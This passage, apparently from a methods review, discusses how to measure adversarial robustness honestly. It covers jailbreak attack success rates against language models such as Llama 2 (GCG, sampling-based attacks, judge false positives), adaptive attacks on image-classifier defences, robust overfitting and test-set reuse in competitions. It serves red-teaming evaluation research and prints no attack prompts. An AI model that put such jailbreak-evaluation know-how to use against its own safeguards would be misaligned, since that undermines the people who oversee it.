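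When an attacker has full access to a fixed classifier, extra search brings the measured robust accuracy closer to the true one. Carlini and colleagues report that using at least ten random starting points has worked well in earlier research, and they suggest doubling the number of search steps to check that the attack doesn't get stronger. They think few reasonable threat models would allow an attacker 100 steps but not 1,000.

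Randomness in the system complicates this. Some defences add fresh noise each time they process an image, and language models normally sample their responses, so an attack may succeed once and fail when repeated. If real attackers can keep trying, one success is enough. If they have only one attempt, the researcher should keep the attacked input unchanged, run it again with new randomness and report that result, since otherwise the attack will look too strong.

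The number of attempts matters most when a paper compares attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison between GCG and a method that samples a model's responses under many different settings. The sampling method had an ASR of 89%, and GCG had 31%. But the sampling method got 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings, while GCG got one. If each attempt at a request has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁹²).

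In their own experiment, they drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests at each of the 49 settings, using two Llama 2 chat models. The ASR for a single response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. When a request counted as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the ASR rose as sampling became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it from practically zero to a small chance on others. The average hardly changed, but many of the requests with a small chance succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

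They also gave the smaller of the two models the 160 requests from a large jailbreak comparison, with no jailbreak applied, and sampled 50 responses to each at a very random setting. The ASR was 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the comparison had scored 88% on that model, with about 50 attempts. The two scores came from different judges, so the five-point difference doesn't mean much, but the result is a good reason to include repeated plain requests as a baseline.

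Luo and Han include such a baseline. They give every attack within a category the same number of queries, so an attack with more variants gets fewer repetitions of each. Averaged over six language models, their plain requests had an ASR of 23% with 5 queries per request and 37% with 80. On Vicuna, one of the six, the ASR rose from 58% to 98%. A defence paper that allows 5 attempts and an attack paper that allows 80 could therefore report very different ASRs for the same model, even if both calculated them correctly.

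### Several attacks, fixed or adapted

Taking the worst case over several attacks helps only if they fail on different inputs. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced *AutoAttack*, a widely used test for image classifiers that combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any succeeds. Some classifiers make one or another of the four fail badly, but at least one always worked well in the paper's experiments. Even attacks that broke similar numbers of images often broke different ones. Carlini and colleagues likewise warn that adding a near-copy of an attack achieves little.

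AutoAttack uses the same attack settings for every model and dataset. This suits a ranking, because nobody can tune the attacks harder against one model than against another. But the attacks may be too weak to test a claim about one new defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers cannot automate an *adaptive attack*, one designed for a particular defence, and must tune it to each defence.

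Tuning an attack on the test images does not break the rule about final test data if the classifier is fixed and the claim concerns the classifier. Each success is an image that the classifier gets wrong within the threat model, however many settings the researcher tried before finding it. The measured robust accuracy therefore cannot fall below the true robust accuracy on the test images, and if the model's developers never used those images, they remain a fair sample of new ones. This holds even when the researcher reuses the images adaptively, which severely weakens the guarantees for selected scores. The argument requires that the researcher can check each success with certainty, which is possible for a wrong label on a clearly labelled image but not when a fallible judge decides what counts as a success.

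If a paper claims that one setting of an attack breaks 60% of images, readers will expect that setting to break about 60% of new images. The researcher therefore needs either to choose the setting on development images and score it on others, or to describe a procedure that tunes the setting separately for each image and report the computation this takes.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that some attacks include restarts or a search over their own settings, which gives them an unfair advantage if computation is not limited. Their benchmark, AttackBench, therefore counts every forward and backward pass through the model and stops each attack at the same limit. It then combines the results of all the attacks to find the smallest successful change to each image, and ranks each attack by how close it comes to those smallest changes.

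They applied it to 102 attacks and nine networks. On the CIFAR-10 images, APGD, an attack that is also part of AutoAttack, scored 90.9% of the best possible closeness in one code library and 26% in another. A developer who used the second library would have overestimated a model's robustness, and a fresh set of test images would not have revealed the problem.

### Universal attacks need new inputs

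A *universal attack* is one perturbation or prompt meant to work on many inputs, including ones the attacker has never seen, so the attacker cannot search again for each new input. If a researcher chooses the attack and measures its attack success rate (ASR) on the same inputs, the ASR partly reflects luck and overfitting that won't carry over to new inputs.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) used separate images to compute and test its attack. The researchers looked for a single, nearly invisible pattern that would change a network's label for almost any photograph. They computed it from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, and then added it to the 50,000 images of the validation set. For two of the networks, the pattern changed the label of more than 90% of the validation images. A pattern computed from only 500 images still changed more than 30%. Because the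 validation images weren't used to compute the pattern, these figures support a claim about new photographs.

A second set is no longer unused once the researcher consults it during development. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) describes an earlier method that stopped improving the perturbation when its success on a held-out set no longer rose. Using that set to choose the stopping point made it development data, so a clean estimate would have needed a third set. The bias may be small, since successive versions of one perturbation resemble each other.

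Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the best universal jailbreak prompt's success on the requests used to build it from its success on independent requests. They give the "top-1" score in the paper introducing GPTFuzzer, an automatic jailbreak method, as an example of the first kind of success.

Testing on independent requests can still produce a winner's curse if the researcher uses them to choose among several finished prompts. Suppose a researcher builds ten universal prompts on development requests, tries all ten on 100 new requests and reports the highest ASR. If each prompt has a true ASR of 20% and their sampling errors are independent, the reported figure will be about 6 points too high on average. The researcher should pick one of the ten before opening the new requests, or test the winner on another set of unused requests.

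### Defences tuned against a fixed attack

A developer who adjusts a defence until it stops a particular attack has used that attack as development data. As with R2D2, testing the defence against the same attack on new inputs will not show how well it works against a different attack. The same problem arises when a researcher picks a training checkpoint by its robust accuracy under one attack.

Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences that had appeared at leading machine learning conferences. Nearly all the papers included adaptive attacks, but the team still lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defences substantially below the original claims, using only well-known techniques. A common fault in the papers was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so we can't infer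 from the result what share of all published defences would fail.

They also found a problem with *adversarial training*, in which developers train a model on attacked inputs. If the training attack often fails to find adversarial examples, the model learns to resist only that weak attack. Many papers claimed that combining a new defence with adversarial training was an improvement, but many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

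An attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak, and evaluators need a way to tell which. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) compare a claim of robustness to a mathematical proof that something is impossible, where a reviewer can reject a faulty step without disproving the theorem. Their test plants adversarial examples in the defended model and checks whether the attack finds them.

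For each test image, the evaluator keeps the network's feature-extraction layers and replaces the last layer with a new one that has two classes. The evaluator trains the new layer to put the original image and mildly altered copies in one class, and copies altered by the full permitted amount in the other. This guarantees that an adversarial example exists for every image. The evaluator then runs the original attack on the modified network, and the attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images.

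The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences failed this test. In one evaluation, the attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time. The code had left part of the network in a training mode that changed its behaviour during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected this and raised the number of search steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example, and the robust accuracy of the real defence fell from 60.15% to about 1%. Another defence was designed to detect attacked images, but the original attack did not account for the detector. An attack adapted to the detector cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

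All thirteen defences in this study were breakable, so "eleven of thirteen" measures how often the test catches a bad evaluation, not how common bad evaluations are. A flawed attack can also pass the test. One passed although the original researchers had aimed it at the model's predicted label, which sometimes made it correct the model's mistakes. The test could not catch this flaw because the modified network never starts with a wrong prediction. The improved attacks on four defences broke them but still failed the test, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist.

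The effect of the choice of attack is clearest in one of those defences. Its robust accuracy was 32.32% under the attack from the original evaluation, 8.16% under a stronger attack and 0.71% under a third. A winner's curse of several percentage points would be a small error compared with that difference of almost 32 points.

### The judge's threshold

Many automatic judges give each response a score and call the attack successful if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real successes but counts more failures as successes. A researcher who sets the threshold after seeing the scored responses can raise the attack success rate to make an attack look strong, or reduce the rate to make a defence look good. It is better to choose the threshold that best matches human labels, but the judge's agreement with those same labels is then a development score, and the attack success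 rate may still be too high or too low.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors change the ASR when each request gets one response. Let α be the true ASR, TPR the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of failures that it accepts by mistake. The average measured ASR is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one of their examples, two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured ASR averages 60% for one system and 46% for the other. The judge's overall accuracy therefore doesn't reveal the problem. By the formula, this gap occurs if the judge accepts 90% of the real successes and 30% of the failures on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second.

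A team can avoid tuning the threshold to its own result by setting it on separately labelled responses. These should come from the same kinds of attack and target model as the final test, because a judge may misclassify one model's refusals but not another's. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge performance separately for each target and each attack. An attack's search may also use a judge, so HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, provides a validation judge separate from the one that computes final scores.

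### Judge errors over many attempts

Repeated attempts multiply the opportunities for a false success. Suppose a model refuses every time, and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of its refusals. If a request counts as broken when the judge accepts any of 100 responses, and the errors are independent, the chance of a false success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

So the judge would mark about 63% of the failed attacks as successes. If the attack truly succeeds on 10% of requests and the judge recognises all of those, the measured attack success rate will be about 67%.

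| False-positive rate per response | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% |

(The entries are the share of failed attacks that the judge marks as successes at least once, rounded.)

The 98% for 392 attempts matches the earlier figure for a model that actually complies 1% of the time. From the final ASR alone, readers can't distinguish that model from one that never complies but is scored by a judge with a 1% false-positive rate. The 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues got from 50 plain attempts could also include some of this error, since a 1% false-positive rate would by itself produce about 40%.

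More attempts on a request make a false success more likely, and the judge's missed successes don't offset this. When an attack produces several real successes, the judge only has to recognise one, so more attempts also make it less likely to miss them all. To keep the chance of a false success below 5% over 100 independent attempts, the judge could wrongly accept only about one response in 2,000.

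A judge's errors on the same request are rarely independent, which usually lowers the share of requests with a false success. Suppose the judge marks 10% of refusals as successes for one request in ten, perhaps because those refusals repeat alarming words from the request, and never errs on the rest. Its average false-positive rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts per request, about 10% of requests will have a false success, instead of the 63% expected from independent errors. An attack that searches for responses the judge will accept can raise this share again, because it selects for the judge's mistakes.

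One remedy is to let the attack's judge choose one of the 100 responses, and have a person or a different judge decide whether it is a real success. If the second judge also has a false-positive rate of 1%, and its errors are unrelated to the first judge's, it will accept only about 1% of the failed attacks. If both judges make the same mistakes, the second check removes almost none of the error, so somebody should read at least a sample of the responses that both accepted.

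## Choosing a robust image model without using the test images

During adversarial training, developers can save a checkpoint of the model after each pass through the training images (an *epoch*), so a run of 200 epochs can produce 200 candidate models. Some are much more robust than others, and the developers have to choose one.

The training itself tries to solve this problem:

min over θ of Σ over training images (x, y) of [ max over permitted δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

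As before, θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the change to the image, and L for the penalty for a wrong output. Developers approximate the inner maximum with an attack, usually *projected gradient descent* (PGD). PGD starts from a random point in the permitted range and calculates which direction of change in each pixel would increase the penalty. It moves every pixel a small step in that direction, pulls any pixel that has left the range back into it, and repeats the process, often 10 times. Developers then adjust the weights to reduce the penalty on the attacked images.

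*Early stopping* means scoring checkpoints on validation images during training and keeping the one that scores best. It makes little difference in ordinary training, because the error on new images usually keeps falling for as long as developers train.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using a 10-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. At epochs 100 and 150 they cut the learning rate, which controls the size of the weight adjustments, to a tenth of its previous value. Shortly after the first cut, robust error on the test images dropped to 43.2%. It then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, even though robust error on the training images kept falling. They named this *robust overfitting*.

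The same thing happened on every dataset tested. The table gives test errors in percent. "Best" is the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error, and "last" is the average of the last five epochs.

| Dataset (largest pixel change) | Robust error, best | Robust error, last | Clean error, best | Clean error, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, house numbers (8/255) | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
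| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes (8/255) | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet (4/255) | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

The ImageNet row is less certain than the others. Rice and colleagues took a published robust model and trained it further, and its error varied a lot between epochs.

Neither smoother learning-rate schedules nor bigger networks removed the effect. A CIFAR-10 network twice as wide as the first reached 41.8% and ended at 48.8%. Five years later, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) still describes robust overfitting as a problem of adversarial training. It compares limits of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255 and finds the effect more severe at the larger ones, so the choice of checkpoint matters most when the attacker is strongest.

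### The TRADES comparison

TRADES was a newer form of adversarial training that penalized the model for giving different outputs on an image and its attacked copy. Its published robust error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, which researchers generally saw as a substantial improvement on ordinary adversarial training.

Rice and colleagues reran the public TRADES code and let it train to the end. The robust error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end of training. They had picked the best checkpoint using the test images, and they report that the published TRADES result also depended on an earlier checkpoint with the best test performance. They then ran ordinary adversarial training with the same network design, 20-step attack and method of picking a checkpoint. Its robust error was 42.3%, slightly better than the published TRADES result.

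Their fuller table shows how the choice of checkpoint determines the result of the comparison. Its best-checkpoint errors are about a percentage point higher because they used a slightly more effective version of the attack.

| Robust error on CIFAR-10 | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 45.0% | 50.6% |

TRADES leads by 6.4 points when its best checkpoint is compared with the last checkpoints from ordinary training. If both methods use their best checkpoint, ordinary training leads by 1.8 points, and if both use their last, TRADES leads by 0.8. (The paper gives 50.6% for the last TRADES checkpoints both here and in the earlier comparison, so that figure may be slightly too low for this version of the attack.) The reported spreads measure variation between epochs, not between repeated runs, so the table isn't enough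 to determine which method is better. But it shows that a lead of 6 points came from early stopping and not from the new penalty. TRADES remained useful, and some later record-setting models were trained with it.

Using the test images to choose a model was wrong for both methods, but it made both look better by a similar and probably small amount. Tuning only one of them distorted the comparison far more. The same mistake can distort comparisons of network size, since the narrower network has a lower error rate at its best checkpoint (43.2%) than the wider one has at the end of training (48.8%).

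A training schedule can also include early stopping without saying so. The TRADES paper described 100 epochs with a first learning-rate cut at epoch 75, but the public code stopped after 76. When Rice and colleagues ran all 100, the checkpoint just after the cut had the best test performance. If somebody chose the number of epochs after seeing test scores, the test images are development data for every result that uses that number, including results from new projects that copy it.

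### Picking with 1,000 training images

Rice and colleagues then tried early stopping without the test images. They held out 1,000 images from the CIFAR-10 training set for validation, trained a smaller network on the rest, and used the validation images to choose a checkpoint. That checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint by test error.

The difference is small partly because CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a robust error near 47% has a standard error of only about 0.5 points. All the checkpoints are tested on the same images, so much of the sampling error cancels out when they are compared. The checkpoints also differ a lot in true robustness. Those from early in training, or from long after the first learning-rate cut, are several points worse than the best, and a sampling error of half a point won't give them the lowest test error. Even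 if all 200 had been equally robust, with independent sampling errors, the lowest test error would have understated the true error by only about 1.4 points.

One run can't show exactly how much choosing a checkpoint by its test error lowers the reported error. The 46.7% is the lowest test error of any checkpoint, so the checkpoint chosen with validation images, at 46.9%, could not have scored lower. The gap may reflect luck in the 46.7% result, a real difference between the checkpoints, or both. If the two checkpoints disagreed on 5% of the test images, the measured difference would have a standard error of about 0.2 points, as large as the difference itself. The experiment also used only one network, one dataset and one set of 1,000 validation images.

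It is good evidence for the more modest claim that 1,000 images are enough to avoid the late rise in error. They would not be enough to rank two good methods. With 1,000 images, a robust error near 47% has a standard error of 1.6 points, and if two models disagree on 10% of the images, the difference between their error rates has a standard error of 1 point. Separating methods half a point apart takes many more images.

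Rice and colleagues also tried to improve the learning-rate schedule. They compared 13 versions by the lowest robust test error each reached during training, so selection could matter here. The best schedule had an error of 46.0%, compared with 46.7% for the original. The schedule most similar to the best one had 46.1%, which suggests that some of the gain is real, but a gain of 0.7 points after 13 tries on the test images needs confirmation on new images.

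### A run with large swings between checkpoints

In another experiment, half of each training batch came from 500,000 extra photographs that an ordinary classifier had labelled. The robust test error then fluctuated by almost 10 percentage points, even after the training error had levelled off. It averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs, compared with 40.2% at the best checkpoint.

In the ordinary run with 1,000 validation images, the checkpoint picked by validation differed from the best one by 0.2 points. Here the gap between a typical late checkpoint and the best one is 6.9 points. Nearly all of the variation reflects real differences between the checkpoints, because scores on 10,000 images have a standard error of about 0.5 points, while the last five checkpoints had a standard deviation of 4.3 points. By the same reasoning as for settings of unequal quality, the winner's curse would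 bias the 40.2% by only about a tenth of a point.

The 40.2% is therefore probably a fair description of that one checkpoint, but somebody who follows the same recipe and stops at the end should expect a figure closer to 47.1%. To get near 40.2%, they would need to pick a checkpoint using attacked validation images, and with 1,000 of those they might pick one that is a point or so worse than the best. Rice and colleagues give no result for this run with a checkpoint picked on validation images, so we don't know how close it would come to 40.2%.

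### When more training data removes the problem

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, added images generated by a diffusion model to the CIFAR-10 training images. They trained with TRADES and set aside the first 1,024 training images for validation. They picked the epoch with the highest validation accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, then measured robust test accuracy with AutoAttack.

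| Generated images | Epoch picked, of 400 | Robust accuracy at that epoch | Robust accuracy at the last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 394 | 63.4% | 63.5% |

Without generated images, training to the end lowered the score by 9 points. With 500,000 or more, it didn't lower the score, so a team with that many could decide in advance to use the last checkpoint. The team would then not need to select a checkpoint, but it would still have other settings to tune.

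Wang and colleagues chose checkpoints without using the test images, but they chose other settings, such as the weight of the TRADES penalty, by test accuracy. The effect is probably small. Seven values of that weight gave robust accuracies between 62.3% and 63.4%, with the top few almost equal, and retraining one model five times gave a standard deviation of 0.12 points. Choosing the best of such similar results could add a few tenths of a point, while their best CIFAR-10 model beat the previous record under this threat model by 4.6 points.

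The validation images may also have been used indirectly. The generator and the classifier that filtered its images were trained on the CIFAR-10 training set, probably including those 1,024 images. This could make the validation scores slightly too high, but it would not affect the test scores.

### Clean or attacked validation images

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest error on clean validation images saves the computation needed to attack them, but it would tend to favour overfitted models. In the first table, clean error on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was lower at the end of training than at the most robust checkpoint.

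Choosing the model with the highest clean accuracy can select one with no robustness. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) studied a low-compute form of adversarial training that uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single large step. With a step of 10/255, the network classified 83.8% of clean test images correctly and 46.1% under a strong PGD attack. With a step of 16/255, clean accuracy rose to 86.1%, the highest of the settings tried for this method, but accuracy under PGD was 0%.

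In *catastrophic overfitting*, a network learns to resist the single-step attack used in training but loses its resistance to stronger attacks, often suddenly. Running PGD on a small batch of training images can detect the collapse, and stopping training at that point recovered a robust accuracy of 40.4%. Training images are enough for this check because the network has overfitted to an attack. Robust overfitting occurs under the same attack used in training and can't be seen on the training images. Running a multi-step attack on held-out images can catch both problems.

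Using clean validation data is still defensible when nobody knows what will go wrong in use. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests models that forecast quantities such as air pollution and wind-turbine power from sensor readings. It simulates eight faults, including noise, drift and stuck sensors. For each method, the researchers tried up to 40 settings and selected one by its error on clean validation data, because they wanted to know which methods stay robust when developers cannot know the type or severity of the fault in advance.

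They also tested selection with faulty validation data. Selecting by the worst error across the eight faults gave a different variant in 18 of 28 searches, across seven methods and four datasets. They then checked whether three of the methods made forecasts more or less sensitive to faults than an untreated model. The direction stayed the same in 10 of 12 cases, and the two reversals were close to zero.

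The choice of validation data changed most of the selected models but few of the conclusions about methods. Some measured effects still changed considerably. On the air-pollution data, training with simulated faults reduced the ratio of faulty to clean error by an average of 0.039 when models were selected on clean data and 0.090 when they were selected on faulty data. Average clean error hardly changed.

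These numbers come from random faults in time series, so they don't apply to attacks on images, but the reasoning about validation data does. A claim of robustness to any pixel change up to 8/255 specifies which changes count, so validation images attacked within that limit match the claim. If the claim also covers unforeseen kinds of change, choosing a model using the same kinds that appear in the final test overstates how robust it would be to other kinds.

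### A validation attack weaker than the final attack

A validation attack has to run many times, so researchers usually choose one that needs little computation. Ten PGD steps on 1,000 images take about a fiftieth of the computation that a training epoch on 50,000 images uses for attacks. AutoAttack takes much longer, so Wang and colleagues ran it only on selected checkpoints.

The weaker attack will overstate robustness, but this does no harm if it does so about equally for every candidate. In one of their runs without generated images, the selected checkpoint had a test accuracy of 55.2% under PGD and 54.6% under AutoAttack, while the last checkpoint had 46.2% and 44.9%. Either attack would have shown that training had gone on too long. They also compared six ways of altering the training images, such as cutting out patches, and their ranking was the same under both attacks except for the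 last two.

The order can change when the candidates differ more. Wang and colleagues varied the number of steps that the image generator took to produce each image. With 10 steps, the trained classifier had an accuracy of 66.2% under PGD and 62.8% under AutoAttack. With 20 steps it had 64.6% and 63.4%. A team choosing by PGD would have taken 10 steps and lost about half a point. (The 66.2% is well above the neighbouring results and may be a misprint.)

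The loss can be much larger if a defence interferes with the attack's gradients, as in the case from Zimmermann and colleagues where robust accuracy fell from 32% to below 1% under better attacks. Such a candidate would score well under a weak validation attack, and a team that tries many candidates is more likely to include one. The final attack would expose the mistake, but only after the team had rejected the better models. The team can reduce this risk by running the strong attack on the validation images for a few finalists before choosing.

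### A procedure for choosing and testing

The following steps keep the test images unused until the end.

1. Set aside validation images from the training set before any training, and keep them out of everything that learns from the training set, including image generators. A thousand images can show when to stop, but comparing similar methods takes more.
2. Fix the validation attack, including its number of steps and restarts. It should be stronger than the training attack if that attack takes only one step.
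3. Train the new method and the baseline with the same number of tries, and pick a checkpoint for each by the same rule.
4. Run the strong attack on the validation images for the finalists, and choose one model for each method.
5. Run the strong final attack on the test images once, and report the result even if it is disappointing.

"Once" applies to the choice of model. If the final attack was badly configured, the team should fix it and attack the same model again, rather than use the test result to pick another checkpoint.

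Reporting results for the last checkpoint is also useful. A large gap between these and the selected checkpoint's results means that the method needs a validation set to work, while a small gap means that readers can probably train to the end.

### Recent robust-training papers

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 follow at least part of this procedure. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) attacks the validation images with PGD in every epoch, uses the results for early stopping, and tests the final models with AutoAttack and, separately, one of AutoAttack's component attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports two checkpoints for every training algorithm it compares, the best on held-out validation data and the last, and tests both with five attacks. Readers can therefore compare the algorithms using the same type of checkpoint for each, which avoids the mistake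 in the TRADES comparison. The new training algorithm it proposes showed no robust overfitting, so its two checkpoints performed similarly.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) studies fast adversarial training of the kind that Wong and colleagues studied. It picks checkpoints by running 10-step PGD on validation data after every epoch, then runs AutoAttack and a second strong attack on the full test set. Without the safeguard that the paper adds, the training method suffers catastrophic overfitting in about half of its runs. None of the four CIFAR-10 runs with the safeguard collapsed, and their robust accuracy averaged 50.45%, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points. Reporting all the runs matters here because the best run without the safeguard would look about as good, and reporting only that run would hide the failures.

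The paper reports this result as 0.46 points above the strongest earlier fast method, but it did not rerun any earlier methods. It follows a benchmark's protocol exactly, including the network, the number of epochs and the way of picking a checkpoint, so it isn't comparing a best checkpoint with a last one. Each method's own settings may still have received different amounts of tuning, and the safeguard uses different settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. If two single models give different results on 10% of 10,000 test images, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.3 points. Averaging four runs reduces some of that error, but a little extra tuning could still account for much of a 0.46-point lead.

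## How image robustness competitions and leaderboards divide their data

Competition organisers can prevent entrants from using the test images early by keeping them secret until the end. A research team with access to its own test images has to rely on self-restraint.

### The 2017 competition

In 2017 Google Brain ran a competition at NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes its three tracks. Teams could submit a program that alters images so that an unknown classifier gets them wrong, a program that alters them so that the classifier gives one particular wrong label, or a classifier meant to withstand both.

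The organisers collected new photographs that fit ImageNet's classes, because teams were unlikely to have overfitted to images nobody had used before. They labelled the photographs with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand. Teams received 1,000 of these images, called the DEV set, at the start. The organisers kept another 5,000, called the FINAL set, secret. Three optional development rounds used the DEV set, and only the last round, which used the FINAL set, counted.

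The competition also held out the opponents. The organisers ran every attack against every defence, and no attack could query a defence beforehand. One entrant, Sangxia Huang, tuned an attack by trial and error on the DEV images and came second in both attack tracks. In a separate test on ImageNet photographs, Huang's attack succeeded 87% and 84% of the time against the two adversarially trained networks used to build it, but only 63% and 58% of the time against two similar networks that Huang had held out. An entrant who tested only on the first two networks would have greatly overestimated the attack's success against new ones.

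The published results don't show how much scores fell between the DEV and FINAL images. Kurakin and colleagues plot the top submission's lead over the best baseline, a simple program the organisers supplied. This lead grew in every round, but teams kept improving their programs and their opponents changed too. To isolate the effect of the images, the organisers would have had to score one unchanged submission on both sets against the same opponents.

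The winning defence classified 95.3% of the attacked FINAL images correctly, and the runner-up 92.4%. Because the winner's score is the highest of 107, it tends to overstate the defence's true accuracy. With 5,000 images, this bias is small. It would have been at most about 0.8 points even if all 107 defences had been equally good and their chance errors independent. The top two untargeted attacks scored 78.2% and 77.7%, close enough that chance could have decided their order.

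These scores are averages over all the opponents. Keeping the images secret made the averages trustworthy, but a real attacker would use the attack that works best. Against the most damaging attack, the winning defence classified only 11.8% of the images correctly. The best result of this kind was 53.6%, from the defence that came 24th.

### When the opponents become known

Entrants in 2017 had to publish their code, and a competition with nearly the same rules followed in 2018. *CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018) describes the entries that won both of the later competition's attack tracks and came third in defence. It reports success rates on the 1,000 DEV images and final placings, but no final scores, so the change in results between the DEV images and the final test set is also unknown here.

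On the DEV images, their untargeted attack had a 100% success rate against the defence that had won in 2017. The comparison with 95.3% is not quite fair, because the new rules allowed pixel changes of 32/255, twice the earlier maximum, and the attack had been trained on some of the networks inside that defence. But by 2018 everyone knew which networks the winner had used, which the 2017 attackers had not known.

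The team also tuned its defence against its own attack. The attack tended to make classifiers label images "jigsaw puzzle", so the team changed its defence to give its second choice whenever its first was "jigsaw puzzle". Accuracy against that attack rose from 23.8% to 42.0%, and accuracy against the other attacks stayed the same. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they could do this only because they knew the attack. The gain would have held on new photographs, but probably not against a new attack.

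### Separate images for each decision

*Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) describes a plan for a longer competition, from July to November 2018, in which attacks could query a model up to 1,000 times per image. The organisers planned several sets of images because teams would get feedback throughout.

| Images | Use | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 500 public development images | Debugging and tuning | Teams can experiment without using the official images |
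| 200 validation images | Leaderboard scores, at most one submission a day per track | The daily limit slows adaptation to these images |
| 200 secret images, different in each ranking round | Choosing the five best attacks and models, which all other entries then face | An entry can't become an official opponent through luck on the validation images |
| 500 secret images, never used before | Final ranking | Nothing learned from earlier scores is specific to these images |

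(Another part of the plan gives different numbers, with eight sets of 500 images for intermediate rounds and 500 for the final.)

A limit of one submission a day still allows a team about 120 scores on the same 200 validation images. If a team submitted 120 defences, each with a true attack success rate of 20% and independent random error, the best would look about 7 points better than it was. The challenge scored entries by the size of the image changes, not by success rate, so this figure only indicates how much luck could affect the scores. The ranking rounds and the final each used different images, which would remove that luck.

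To save computation in the ranking rounds, the organisers planned to test all the entries on 10 images, drop the worse half, test the rest on 20, and so on. An entry could drop out early through bad luck on 10 images, and testing on fresh images later can't correct this regret.

Brendel and colleagues also required that a model's answer depend only on the current image. Otherwise a model could store each clean photograph when an attack first submitted it, then recognise the altered copies and repeat its first answer. Keeping the images secret beforehand would not have prevented this, because the model would have received them during the evaluation.

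### RobustBench's public images

Leaderboards, unlike competitions, stay open for years. RobustBench is the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), another image benchmark. RobustBench has no secret images. It scores models on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, or on 5,000 images from ImageNet's validation set. Croce and colleagues drew those 5,000 at random from the set's 50,000 images, fixed the selection and published the image numbers.

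The organisers require each new entry to satisfy three technical restrictions, which exclude randomised classifiers and other models on which standard attacks work poorly. The submitter must also have a public paper and share the model's checkpoint with the organisers, who repeat the evaluation. In the software's documentation, Croce and colleagues show that an entry includes the architecture, any additional training data, the number of forward passes and the robust accuracy reported in the paper.

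These requirements and fields don't cover how the submitter chose the checkpoint or settings. Submitters have the images, labels and evaluation code, so they may have tuned on the same images that produce their score, and readers can't tell from the leaderboard whether they did. Wang and colleagues, for example, chose some settings by test accuracy, but nothing in their entry indicates this.

The effect is probably too small to matter for large differences between models, but it could change the ranking of models with close scores. In the documentation's ImageNet table, the top two models have robust accuracies of 59.68% and 59.56%, a difference of six images out of 5,000. The scores look more precise than they are because AutoAttack gives nearly the same result each time. For one CIFAR-10 model, four runs with different seeds averaged 62.82% with a standard deviation of 0.016 points, but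 the sampling error from using only 10,000 images is about 30 times larger.

Some direct evidence on overfitting to the CIFAR-10 images comes from Croce and colleagues, who attacked their collected models on the new images from Recht and colleagues' replication. Models with higher robust accuracy on the old images tended to have higher robust accuracy on the new ones, so the earlier finding about ordinary accuracy seems to extend to accuracy under attack. As before, a loss shared by all the models wouldn't show up in this correlation.

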